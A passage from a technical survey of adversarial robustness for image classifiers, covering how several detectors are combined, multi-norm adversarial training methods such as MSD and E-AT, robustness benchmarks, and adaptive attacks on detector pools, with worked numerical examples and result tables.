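Detectors that don't produce probabilities are harder still to include. Granese and colleagues say the method can combine any supervised or unsupervised detectors whose output can be read as a probability over two outcomes. Feature squeezing, for example, measures a difference between two predictions, so someone has to decide how large a difference corresponds to a probability of 0.9. That decision can determine whether feature squeezing has the highest output in the pool.

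Because the combined answer depends only on the highest and lowest outputs, one bad detector can do a lot of damage. Granese and colleagues warned in 2023 that a malicious actor could poison the detectors and drastically reduce the aggregator's reliability. A detector rigged to output 0.01 for every input would hold the combined answer at or below about 0.514, even if every other detector was certain of an attack. Inputs could still be ranked, since q would rise with the highest output, but the values of q would fall in a narrow range and wouldn't reflect the other outputs.

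Adding honest detectors can cause a milder form of this problem. A new detector can widen the gap between the highest and lowest outputs but never narrow it. In a large pool, most images may have one output near 0 and another near 1, which puts the combined answer close to 0.5 for clean and attacked images alike. In one 2024 test on SVHN, adding NSS to the four detectors lowered the AUROC from 94.6% to 87.4%, although NSS scored 91.2% alone. The defender should therefore choose each new detector to cover an arm that the others miss.

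### What "zero-shot" means

In machine learning, "zero-shot" usually describes a model that performs a task without seeing examples of it. The 2024 paper applies the term to the aggregator, which has no parameters to learn. The aggregator computes its weights from the outputs for the current image and then discards them, so the defender needs no training images for it and can add or remove a detector at any time. The detectors do need training, which took Granese and colleagues about an hour and 45 minutes per detector.

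The drawback of having nothing to learn is that the aggregator never improves with experience. Even if one detector raised false alarms on a thousand clean images in a row, the aggregator would give its next alarm as much weight as its first.

### Averages and maximums

The simplest alternatives are averaging the outputs and taking the highest one. Neither needs data, so both would count as zero-shot in the same sense. The table compares the three rules on four images.

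| Detectors' outputs | Average | Maximum | Minimax aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.575 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.575 |
| 0.01, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.425 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The rules rank different images as the most suspicious. The aggregator ranks the last image highest, which every detector scores as mildly suspicious, ahead of the second, which three detectors score as almost certainly an attack. It does so because it guards against the worst case, and the one detector that gives the second image 0.10 could be correct.

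Averaging works well when all the detectors are meant to measure the same thing and make independent errors, since the errors partly cancel. It is less suitable when each detector recognises only one arm, because the detector that is right will usually be in the minority.

The maximum suits specialists better, and the minimax aggregator's assumption that every detector in the pool is effective arguably favours it. An effective detector seldom raises an alarm on a clean image, but it may well miss attacks from arms it wasn't trained on. An alarm is then strong evidence of an attack, while a low output may only mean that the attacker used another arm. The maximum takes this difference into account. The minimax aggregator treats a confident "clean" and a confident "attacked" as equally informative, so a detector at 0.01 can cancel three at 0.90.

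Taking the maximum lets false alarms accumulate. If each of four detectors flags 5% of clean images and their errors are independent, the combined detector will flag 18.5% of clean images (1 − 0.95⁴). One noisy detector could make the whole system useless, whereas with the minimax aggregator, a confident low output can keep the combined score low.

The 2024 results don't show which effect matters more. Granese and colleagues compared their aggregator with NSS and with the individual detectors in its pool, but not with the average or maximum of the same four outputs. The comparison therefore can't show whether the minimax weights do better than these simpler rules. Anyone repeating the tests could add the average, the maximum and the midpoint with almost no extra computation, because all three use outputs the detectors have already produced.

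A defender who has some clean images can also make the maximum safer by setting a separate threshold for each of the four detectors, so that each flags 0.25% of clean images. An alarm is raised if any detector passes its threshold. The combined false alarm rate on similar images would then be at most about 1%, however the detectors' errors overlap. The detectors also wouldn't need to produce calibrated probabilities, since each one's score is compared only with its own scores on clean images.

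### Trained combinations and the claim to be first

A defender who has both clean and attacked images can train a model to combine the detectors' scores. A common choice is logistic regression, which gives each detector a fixed weight, adds up the weighted scores and converts the total to a probability. Training can reduce the weight of an unreliable detector and correct for an overconfident one, and the scores can be on any scale.

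But someone has to choose the training attacks, which brings back the problem that multi-armed testing exposed in supervised detectors. If all the attacked images came from PGD with the ACE loss, the regression might rely almost entirely on the detector trained on ACE. An alarm from the Gini detector would then have little effect on the result, and an attacker could exploit this by switching losses. The minimax aggregator isn't fitted to anything, so it can't overfit to one attack.

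An earlier ensemble, ENAD (short for "ENsemble Adversarial Detector"), needs more than a defender in the 2024 setting would have. *Unity is strength* (2021) introduced it as a framework that combines scores from three kinds of detector:

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations are from those typical of a class, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction.
- LID is the same method as in the 2022 tests.
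- A one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal data and treats anything outside it as suspicious.

All three work on the classifier's hidden features, so ENAD wouldn't suit a defender who can see only the classifier's logits. They also need data to establish what normal activations look like.

*Unity is strength* reports that ENAD outperformed all competing methods in the large majority of settings. The paper predates the 2022 scoring rule, however, so its results don't show how ENAD would do if it had to catch every successful copy of an image. The case for combining detectors is similar to Granese and colleagues', since each of the three methods in ENAD exploits a different property of the data. Like the minimax aggregator, ENAD can also accommodate other detectors.

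The framework in the 2023 paper by Granese and colleagues was not the first to combine detectors, because ENAD appeared in November 2021. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was "the first to combine the expertise of different adversarial examples detectors" and to address simultaneous attacks. Older methods, such as KD-BU, had also combined several signals in one detector.

The sentence is easier to defend if both halves have to be true together, since ENAD's stated aim was to improve detection in general, not to defend against an attacker with several arms. The 2024 paper's list of contributions leaves out the claim to be first at combining detectors. Unlike ENAD, the minimax aggregator can combine detectors without any data and comes with a precise, if limited, guarantee.

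## Training the classifier against several kinds of noise

A detector does not make the classifier itself harder to fool. A defender who can retrain the classifier could instead train it to label altered images correctly, whichever arm of the attack produced them.

Robust training does this for a single arm. It looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

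where Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make, ℓ is the loss and the sum runs over the training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes this as the dominant approach.

Danskin's theorem makes the problem manageable because it implies that the trainer can first find the worst change to each image, then adjust the weights as if that change were fixed. PGD only approximates the worst change, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the method works well in practice.

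With several arms, Δ becomes the union of the changes each arm allows. On CIFAR10, researchers often use budgets of 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, and an altered image is allowed if it stays within any one of the three. Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every attack in every norm. This worst-case score can't exceed the accuracy in the hardest norm. Evaluators don't need to discard failed attacks here, since the defender wants attacks to fail.

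### Average, maximum or steepest step

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to train against a union, now usually called AVG and MAX. For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

1. Run a separate attack on each image in each norm, which gives three altered copies.
2. Calculate the classifier's loss on each copy.
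3. For AVG, average the three losses. For MAX, keep only the highest.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the result.

If the three losses for an image are 0.3, 0.6 and 2.1, AVG uses their mean, 1.0, and MAX uses the largest, 2.1. MAX directly targets the union, but when the losses are 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, it discards two copies that would have been almost as useful. AVG uses all three, but the classifier may then do well in two norms and badly in the third.

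Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, objected that each attack in AVG and MAX searches only within its own norm. Their method, multi steepest descent (MSD), builds one altered copy and reconsiders the norm at every step:

1. Start from the clean image and compute the gradient of the loss.
2. Take a trial step in each norm. If a trial goes over that norm's budget, bring it back to the nearest point within the budget.
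3. Keep the trial with the highest loss and continue from there.
4. After a fixed number of steps (50 on CIFAR10), adjust the weights to lower the loss on the final copy.

The steepest step depends on the norm. For the four-pixel classifier with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2, the L∞ step changes every pixel by the same amount, the L2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, and the L1 step changes only the third pixel. Changing one pixel at a time is slow on a real image, so in practice the L1 step changes several. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the image changes, so the best kind of step can differ from one step to the next. Every trial fits one of the three budgets, so the final copy does too.

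### What the methods cost and achieve

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with each method and reported a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX. Croce and Hein (2021) repeated the comparison in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* and found that MAX and MSD tied.

The table gives their accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, alongside the earlier union figures. The times are in seconds per pass through the training data, measured while fine-tuning the same type of network.

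| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union | Union in Maini and colleagues | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 15.6 | 151 |
| L2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 27.5 | – |
| L1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 | 0.0 | – |
| AVG | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 479 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 34.9 | 466 |
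| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 65.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 47.0 | 306 |
| Random norm per batch | 83.9 | 40.7 | 68.0 | 54.0 | 40.4 | – | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | – | 160 |

AVG and MAX take about three times as long as training in one norm because they run three attacks. MSD takes only about twice as long because its three trial steps share one gradient.

Most of the disagreement over MAX comes from L1 attacks, where it scored 39.4% in the earlier test and 48.6% in the later one. The L1 attack used in training may explain the difference, because MAX can only learn from the copies its attacks find. Maini and colleagues also trained AVG and MAX with an L2 budget of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 used in testing, because this gave the best results for both, while MSD needed no such adjustment.

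They found something similar on MNIST, where MSD reached 58.4%, MAX 42.1% and AVG 34.9%. Only 10% of the settings they tried for MAX gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of the settings for MSD gave more than 50%. The evidence that MSD is easier to tune therefore seems stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Based on the later figures, a defender would choose MSD over MAX mainly to cut training time by a third.

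In every multi-norm row, the union accuracy is within two points of the L∞ accuracy, so nearly every image classified correctly under the L∞ attack is also classified correctly under the other two. By contrast, LID and KD-BU scored much lower in the 2022 detector tests when they had to catch copies made with every loss. Tramèr and Boneh saw the same overlap between attacks in their classifiers and suggested that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the noise.

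### Leaving out the middle norm

Extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT) uses only L1 and L∞ attacks, and applies one of them to each batch. Its L2 accuracy of 66.4% in the table is still slightly higher than that of MAX, which trains on L2 attacks directly.

For a linear classifier, the reason is simple. An L∞ attack can lower the total by at most its budget times the sum of the absolute weights. For an L1 attack, the limit is the budget times the largest absolute weight, and for an L2 attack, it is the budget times the length of the weight vector. The square of that length never exceeds the sum of the absolute weights times the largest one. For the four-pixel classifier, the square is 18 and the product is 8 × 3 = 24. So if no L1 attack with budget ε₁ and no L∞ attack with budget ε∞ can change the label, no L2 attack with a budget up to √(ε₁ε∞) can either. With an L1 budget of 12 and an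 L∞ budget of 8/255, this is about 0.61, which covers the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

Croce and Hein get almost the same number from a geometric argument, and conjecture that it holds approximately for deep networks. To check, they trained networks with different pairs of budgets that had the same product ε₁ε∞. The networks had similar L2 accuracies, as the argument predicts.

The method is cheap enough to convert a large network that is already robust in one norm. During this fine-tuning, E-AT chooses between the two attacks in proportion to the classifier's recent error under each, so if the error is 60% in L1 and 40% in L∞, it attacks 60% of batches in L1. (This is a real bandit problem, unlike the one facing the attacker in the 2024 model.)

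Three passes through the CIFAR10 training data, plus extra images, raised a large L∞-robust network's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its L∞ accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%. The researchers knew of no higher reported union accuracy. On ImageNet, a single pass raised an image transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%, with budgets of 4/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 255 in L1.

### Why robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

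Tramèr and Boneh used a simple artificial classification problem to show that some pairs of attacks can be impossible to resist together. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, both equally likely, and two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with a fixed probability and −y otherwise.
- Many weak features, x₁ to x_d, each follow a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

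Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, η is 0.02, and a classifier that answers with the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. A classifier that instead adds up the weak features and answers with the sign of the sum is right 97.7% of the time, because the sum averages 200 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of 100.

An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can hardly affect x₀, but moving every weak feature by 0.04 shifts their sum by 400 and reduces the second rule's accuracy to 2.3%. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change x₀ from +1 to −1, which reduces the first rule's accuracy to zero. Using that budget on the weak features instead would shift their sum by only 2.

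| Rule | Accuracy under the L∞ attack | Accuracy under the L1 attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95.0% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Sign of the sum of weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |

No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks. If the L∞ attacker shifts all the weak features of an input with label +1 by −2η, and the L1 attacker reverses x₀ in an input with label −1, the resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell which label is correct. If it answers +1 on some share of these inputs, it gets that share wrong under the L1 attack and the rest wrong under the L∞ attack. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 100%, and the same holds with the labels swapped.

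Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They also proved that L∞ noise is nearly mutually exclusive with small rotations and shifts in a version of this problem where the features form a grid. Moving the image hides the strong feature among the weak ones, so a classifier has to ignore the positions where that feature might be, which leaves the classifier vulnerable to L∞ noise.

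The conflict depends on the budgets as well as the norms. If the L1 budget were 0.5, the attacker couldn't reverse x₀, and the first rule would be 95% accurate under both attacks. The artificial problem is also much simpler than classifying photographs, and the proof doesn't show that the features of real images divide so neatly.

On CIFAR10 the conflict was much milder. Tramèr and Boneh trained wide residual networks with budgets of 4/255 in L∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, in L1. A network trained only on L∞ noise was 71.0% accurate under L∞ attacks, and one trained only on L1 noise was 66.2% accurate under L1 attacks. A single network could reach a union accuracy of 66.2% if training on both kinds of noise didn't reduce its accuracy against either, and if the images that each network got wrong overlapped as much as possible. MAX reached 61.1% and AVG reached 59.4%.

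Part of that 5.1-point gap comes from the training method. Maini and colleagues later reached 63.2% with MSD at the same budgets, which leaves a gap of 3.0 points. They tried to match the earlier attacks, but small differences in testing could account for some of the improvement. In their experiments, restarting the attacks up to ten times lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so all of these figures may be too high.

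Tramèr and Boneh also found that networks trained with AVG or MAX resisted both kinds of noise on training images, with 100% accuracy, but not on new images. They suggest that the networks memorised the training images because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks.

Another of their observations points to a weakness in AVG. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR10 image leaves black pixels at the edges. A system could look for these and send the image to a network trained on rotations, and send everything else to a network trained on L∞ noise. This would have the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, but the network trained with AVG didn't match it. (The system might still have a poor union accuracy, because an L∞ attack needs to fool only the network that receives the image.)

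*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) extends the question to 21 attacks, including semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour instead of adding noise. The experiment started from an L∞-robust CIFAR10 network and measured how training on one attack affected robustness to the others. Training on an Lp attack improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to Lp attacks. The gains and losses summed to −0.355. The starting network may explain some of this imbalance, since it had a lot of L∞ robustness to lose.

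### Networks that only look robust

Training on gradient-based attacks can also produce gradient masking. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh traced this to filters in the first layer of networks trained on L∞ noise. The filters output zero until a pixel's brightness passes a threshold close to the L∞ budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so L∞ noise can't lift them over the threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can lift a few pixels over the threshold by concentrating the change on them. But the gradient is zero below the threshold, so PGD can't find which pixels to change.

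Networks trained with AVG and MAX learned the same trick. Their union accuracy on MNIST was only about 50%, although separate networks, each trained on one norm, did well.

Maini and colleagues found an extreme case on CIFAR10, where a network trained only on L1 PGD had an accuracy of 69.1% under that attack but 8.4% under the Pointwise Attack, which doesn't use gradients. A defender who tested the network only with L1 PGD would have missed this weakness. The researchers recommend testing with a broad set of attacks and several random restarts, because gradient-free attacks in particular get stronger with more tries.

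### Attacks the trainer did not expect

A classifier trained on three norms may still meet an attack that fits none of them. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, describe this as a game between a learner, who trains the classifier, and an attacker:

1. The rules specify a set K of attacks that can occur in use, a set K_learner of attacks that the learner may use in training, and a tolerance γ.
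2. The learner trains a classifier with the training data and the attacks in K_learner.
3. The learner wins if the classifier's error against K is at most γ times the lowest error that any classifier of the same kind could achieve. Otherwise the attacker wins.

If γ is 1.2 and the lowest possible error is 40%, the learner's error must be 48% or less. This error can be the average over the attacks, weighted by how often each occurs, or the error under the worst attack. The rules can also set a separate limit for each attack.

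The outcome depends heavily on how much the two knowledge sets, K and K_learner, overlap. If they are the same, the learner has full knowledge, as when AVG, MAX and MSD train and test on the same three norms. If they overlap but differ, the learner has partial knowledge. Dai and colleagues consider this the most realistic case for images, because an attacker can use both known attacks and ones nobody has invented yet. If the sets have nothing in common, the learner has no knowledge, as when the learner prepared for faint noise across the whole image but the attacker can only paste a sticker over part of it.

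Dai and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 2,880 tests. The attacks used L1, L2 and L∞ noise, colour changes, small shifts of individual pixels, elastic distortion, two methods based on JPEG compression, and changes limited by a measure of perceived difference. None of the classifiers had trained on all nine types, so the leaderboard measures how well classifiers perform with partial or no knowledge of the attacks.

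Their main metric, the competitiveness ratio, accounts for some attacks being harder to resist than others. It divides the classifier's accuracy under an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained specially for that attack, and multiplies by 100. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 40%, 30% and 2% under three attacks, and the specially trained ResNet-18s reach 50%, 60% and 40%. The ratios are 80, 50 and 5, so the average is 45 and the worst is 5.

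The best average ratio was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30, so every classifier's accuracy under its worst attack was at most 3.3%. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack, because CIFAR10 has ten equally common classes, and it would have ranked first on the worst-case leaderboard. Even 3.30 is a generous measure of worst-case robustness, because it considers one attack at a time, and an attacker who could choose the best of the 180 attacks for each image would do at least as well.

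Training on more attacks didn't guarantee a better average. The classifier with the second-highest average ratio, 65.44, trained only on L2 noise, but with a million extra synthetic images. Extra data raised the score of the leading method, which trained on three norms, from 63.54 to 67.76.

Extra data barely improved the worst-case ratio, and longer training lowered it. Dai and colleagues traced the decline to elastic distortion, the only type of attack for which the worst ratio fell as training continued. The smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had higher ratios than ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, perhaps because the larger ones fitted the training attacks too closely.

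The stability constant measures how suddenly robustness drops when an attack changes slightly. It is calculated from pairs of attacks that are about equally difficult, one of them from K_learner. An attack's difficulty is its specialist's error. For each pair, the difference in the classifier's accuracy is divided by the difference in difficulty. If the specialists' errors are 40% and 41% and the classifier's accuracies are 50% and 30%, the ratio is 20. The published constant is the largest ratio over all such pairs.

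This makes the constant very sensitive to near-ties in estimated difficulty. The classifier with the best average ratio had a constant of 1,901. Since accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, that value must come from two attacks whose estimated difficulty differed by about 0.05 points or less. Retraining the specialists could easily change such a small difference, so the constant is less reliable than the competitiveness ratio.

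Training on several norms gives some protection against unfamiliar attacks. Croce and Hein tested classifiers on eight attacks that were not used to train any of them, including L0 noise, stickers, altered borders, fog and snow. Against all eight together, E-AT had an accuracy of 15.9% and MAX 15.3%, while the best classifier trained in one norm had 8.6%. This is a clear improvement, but an attacker using all eight could still fool E-AT on about five out of six images.

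### Several kinds of noise in one image

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker picks one kind of noise for each image. An attacker who combines several may do better.

Tramèr and Boneh let their attacker divide a shared budget between two kinds of noise in any proportion, such as half for L∞ noise and half for rotation. They proved that for a linear classifier, dividing the budget between two Lp norms never beats using the better one alone. The proof doesn't cover rotation, because rotation doesn't simply add something to each pixel. They showed that combining rotation with L∞ noise can be stronger than either alone, even against a linear classifier.

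Their tests on networks trained with MAX largely agreed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Kinds of noise | Attacker picks one per image | Attacker combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR10 | L∞ and rotation or shift | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST | L∞ and rotation or shift | 83.8 | 62.6 |

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, studied a stronger attacker, who applies up to six kinds of change one after another, each with its own full budget. The attacker can alter an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it, and add L∞ noise.

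The order of the changes matters because each one acts on the result of the previous one. Suppose an attacker adds 0.2 to every pixel's brightness and multiplies it by 0.8 to lower the contrast, with values limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the brightness change comes first, pixels at 0.8 and 0.9 both reach the limit of 1 and then fall to 0.8, so the difference between them disappears. If the contrast change comes first, they end up at 0.84 and 0.92.

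Six kinds of change can come in 720 orders, too many to try for every image. Hsiung and colleagues search for a good order as follows:

1. Give every kind of change a weight at each of the six positions, with the weights for each kind and each position adding up to 1.
2. Build a trial image by blending all six changes at each position according to the weights.
3. Use the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights, then rescale them so that they still add up to 1.
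4. Convert the weights into an actual order.

A version of projected gradient descent (PGD) adjusts the size of each change. It works on settings such as the angle of rotation, whereas ordinary PGD works on the pixels.

Their defence, generalised adversarial training (GAT), trains the classifier on these combined images. It starts from an L∞-robust network, because training from scratch was unstable. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50. "Five kinds" leaves out L∞ noise. The attacker searches for the order in which to apply the noise, except where the column is labelled "random order".

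| Dataset | Training | Clean | Five kinds | Six kinds, random order | Six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Standard | 95.2 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR10 | L∞ only | 87.0 | 21.3 | 10.8 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR10 | GAT, random order | 82.3 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR10 | GAT, searched order | 82.1 | 66.6 | 32.3 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 76.1 | 20.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | L∞ only | 62.4 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
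| ImageNet | GAT, random order | 60.0 | 38.9 | 18.5 | 11.8 |

Searching for the order in which to apply all six kinds of noise made the attack substantially stronger against every robust network. On CIFAR10, it lowered the accuracy of the better GAT network from 32.3% to 21.8%. Searching during training helped much less. It added three percentage points of accuracy under the strongest attack but raised the training time from about 16 hours to 28 on eight graphics processors.

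L∞ training made the networks worse at handling the other five kinds of change, with accuracy falling from 44.2% to 21.3% on CIFAR10. The artificial problem predicts this sort of conflict. This result doesn't fit well with the 2025 finding that Lp training helps against most semantic attacks, although that experiment used different attacks and didn't combine them in this way.

GAT's gains were mostly against colour changes and rotation. On ImageNet, its accuracy fell gradually from 51.0% when the attacker changed only the hue to 38.9% when the attacker used all five kinds of change, then dropped to 11.8% when the attacker also added L∞ noise.

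The tests used the same attack method as the training, which may make GAT look more robust than it is. Dai and colleagues also question a related benchmark by the same group. Its colour changes and rotations apply to the whole image, and are weaker than attacks that adjust the colour or position of each pixel separately. A classifier could do well on the benchmark and still fail against these per-pixel attacks.

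### Certified robustness and recent results

All the accuracies above are upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead.

For a linear classifier, the proof takes one division. The four-pixel classifier's total is 0.2 and its largest weight is 3, so no L1 change smaller than 0.2/3, or about 0.067, can bring the total to zero. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, so the proof has to cover every image within the budget.

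Croce and Hein earlier developed a method that gives guarantees in every Lp norm from L1 to L∞. It adds a term to the training loss that enlarges the regions around each image where the label provably can't change, and it relies on the same geometry as E-AT. But they acknowledge that it works only for small networks and fairly small budgets. Tramèr and Boneh had expected certified methods to struggle with several kinds of noise, because even for one kind, the guaranteed robustness was already much lower than the robustness measured by attacks, and covering more kinds would probably widen the gap.

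*S2O* (2026) improves an existing uncertified multi-norm method by adding a training term based on statistics of the network's weights. It reports state-of-the-art union accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with L∞, L2 and L1 budgets of (2/255, 0.5, 12) and (8/255, 1.5, 12).

These results aren't directly comparable with the 51.2% that Croce and Hein reached, because the budgets differ and their network was much larger. L2 attacks are harder to leave out of training in both new settings. By the rule for linear classifiers, resisting the L1 and L∞ attacks guarantees resistance to L2 changes of only about 0.31 in one setting, where 0.5 is required, and 0.61 in the other, where the requirement is 1.5.

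Papers don't all define union robustness the same way. *Generalist++* (2025) compares its method with AVG, MSD and E-AT, but defines union robustness as the average of the accuracies under L∞ and L2 attacks. A classifier with accuracies of 40% and 70% would score 55% by that definition, while its union accuracy in the usual sense could be at most 40%.

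## Testing against an attacker who knows the detector

Every attack in a multi-armed test targets only the classifier, so an altered copy of an image that also evades the detector does so by chance. A detector can therefore pass the test even if an attacker who searched for its weaknesses could evade it with a copy of almost every image.

An adaptive attack takes the detector into account when searching for an adversarial input. Most published detectors have failed against such attacks. Carlini and Wagner found this for ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017).

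### How much each attacker has to know

| Attacker | About the classifier | About the detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed, with black-box arms | Its outputs | Nothing |
| Multi-armed, with white-box arms | Its weights | Nothing |
| Adaptive, with home-made copies of the detectors | Its weights | Their designs, and images for training the copies |
| Fully adaptive | Its weights | Every detector's weights, the current pool and the rule that combines it |

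In 2023, Granese and colleagues suggested that some multi-armed attacks may do just as much damage as adaptive ones, despite needing less information.

Their results support this for NSS, whose AUROC fell to 9.4% against 13 arms designed without knowledge of it, but not for the aggregator. The aggregator's AUROC was 88.9% against the same 13 arms and 38.5% against adaptive attacks at the same budget. So the argument holds for a detector with a blind spot that some standard attack happens to hit, but once the defender has covered the blind spot, knowing the detectors helps the attacker a great deal.

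### Adaptive attacks on the aggregator

Granese and colleagues ran the adaptive tests on CIFAR10 with their pool of four small detectors. The setting α controls how strongly each attack targets the detectors in addition to the classifier. At α = 0, the attack targets only the classifier. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10, and attacked the detectors either one at a time or all together. They kept the worst-case rule for scoring.

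The table gives the aggregator's AUROC in per cent for some of the groups. The adaptive columns use α = 0.1, which generally did the most damage.

| Norm and budget | Classifier only | Detectors one at a time | Detectors all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 5 | 62.1 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| L1, 40 | 92.1 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| L2, 2 | 91.9 | 54.6 | 49.0 |
| L∞, 0.03125 | 82.3 | 45.3 | 40.2 |
| L∞, 0.125 | 88.9 | 48.6 | 38.5 |
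| L∞, 0.25 | 95.9 | – | 36.5 |
| L∞, 0.5 | 94.6 | 62.1 | 36.7 |

Under worst-case scoring, an AUROC of 36.5% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, so the false positive rate is easier to interpret. At an L∞ budget of 0.25, with the threshold set to catch 95% of attacked images, the aggregator flagged 8.8% of clean images when the attacker ignored the detectors and 96.4% when the attacker targeted all four, too many for it to be of practical use.

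The true worst-case AUROC may be lower still. When the attacks targeted all four detectors, AUROC was lowest at the smallest non-zero α in every group and increased as α rose from there. At the L∞ budget of 0.25, for example, it was 36.5% at α = 0.1 and 65.4% at α = 10. The most harmful α could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but the tests sampled only one value between them. An evaluator who finds the worst result at the edge of the tested range should extend the range or test more values between those already sampled.

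A stronger attacker can weaken detection without knowing the detectors. Granese and colleagues also tested the aggregator against the four attacks in AutoAttack, which target only the classifier. At the L∞ budget of 0.25, the aggregator's AUROC was 76.8%, compared with 95.9% against the usual 12 arms, even though AutoAttack gave the attacker a third as many tries. Some of the loss that might be blamed on adaptive attacks could therefore come from using a weak set of ordinary attacks for comparison.

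Granese and colleagues then trained stronger versions of the four detectors on adaptive attacks and tested them at the same budget. The individual detectors had AUROCs between 26.3% and 36.2%, and the aggregator had 54.6%. They take this as evidence that the aggregator does more than copy its best detector, which seems fair. But at the threshold that caught 95% of attacks, the aggregator still flagged 73.0% of clean images, so it wouldn't be usable.

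The appendix to the 2024 paper by Granese and colleagues gives the same adaptive results as the 2023 one, so the two papers count as one test. As of October 2026, no other group seems to have published an adaptive test of the aggregator.

### Is a redundant pool too expensive to attack?

Granese and colleagues expect a redundant pool of detectors to take a lot of effort to attack, because an attacker has to defeat every detector that can recognise the attack, but they did not test this.

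Including four detectors in the attack seems to take very little extra computation, because the attacker already has to compute gradients through the much larger classifier. Each detector in the pool has three layers of 256 nodes, or very roughly 130,000 weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and uses most of them many times on each image. Larger detectors would take more computation, but an attacker can usually add their losses together and search once, so the computation should grow roughly in line with the size of the pool.

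The cost in information is more serious, because the attacker has to find out what is in the pool and the defender can change it. Even here, the test results are discouraging. Except at the largest L∞ budget, attacks on one detector at a time did at least 80% as much damage in the table as attacks on all four. This suggests that an attacker with partial or outdated knowledge could still do a lot of harm. (It doesn't prove it, since someone who attacks each detector in turn still needs to know them all.)

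One likely reason is that the four detectors are so alike. They have the same architecture, take the same ten numbers as input and were trained on PGD attacks with the same norm and budget, so noise that fools one will often fool another. A pool that also contained NSS, which uses pixels, might be harder to fool, but the adaptive tests didn't include one. In 2017, He, Wei and colleagues had already concluded that ensembles of weak defences are not strong.

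The aggregation rule may make matters worse, because one very confident "clean" output can cancel several alarms. Each added detector therefore also gives the attacker another way through. A defender relying on redundancy should test taking the maximum score as well, because the attacker then has to get past every detector.

### The best noise against several models

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, studied a related problem in which a defender picks one of several classifiers at random for each input. They treated it as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender chooses the probability of picking each classifier, and the attacker chooses a noise vector within an L2 budget or picks at random among several such vectors.

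An attacker might do better by choosing noise at random than by always using the same one. Suppose that noise A fools classifiers 1 and 2, noise B fools 2 and 3, and noise C fools 1 and 3. If the attacker always uses the same noise, one classifier remains completely accurate, and the defender can use that one. But if the attacker picks A, B or C at random, any classifier the defender chooses is right only a third of the time.

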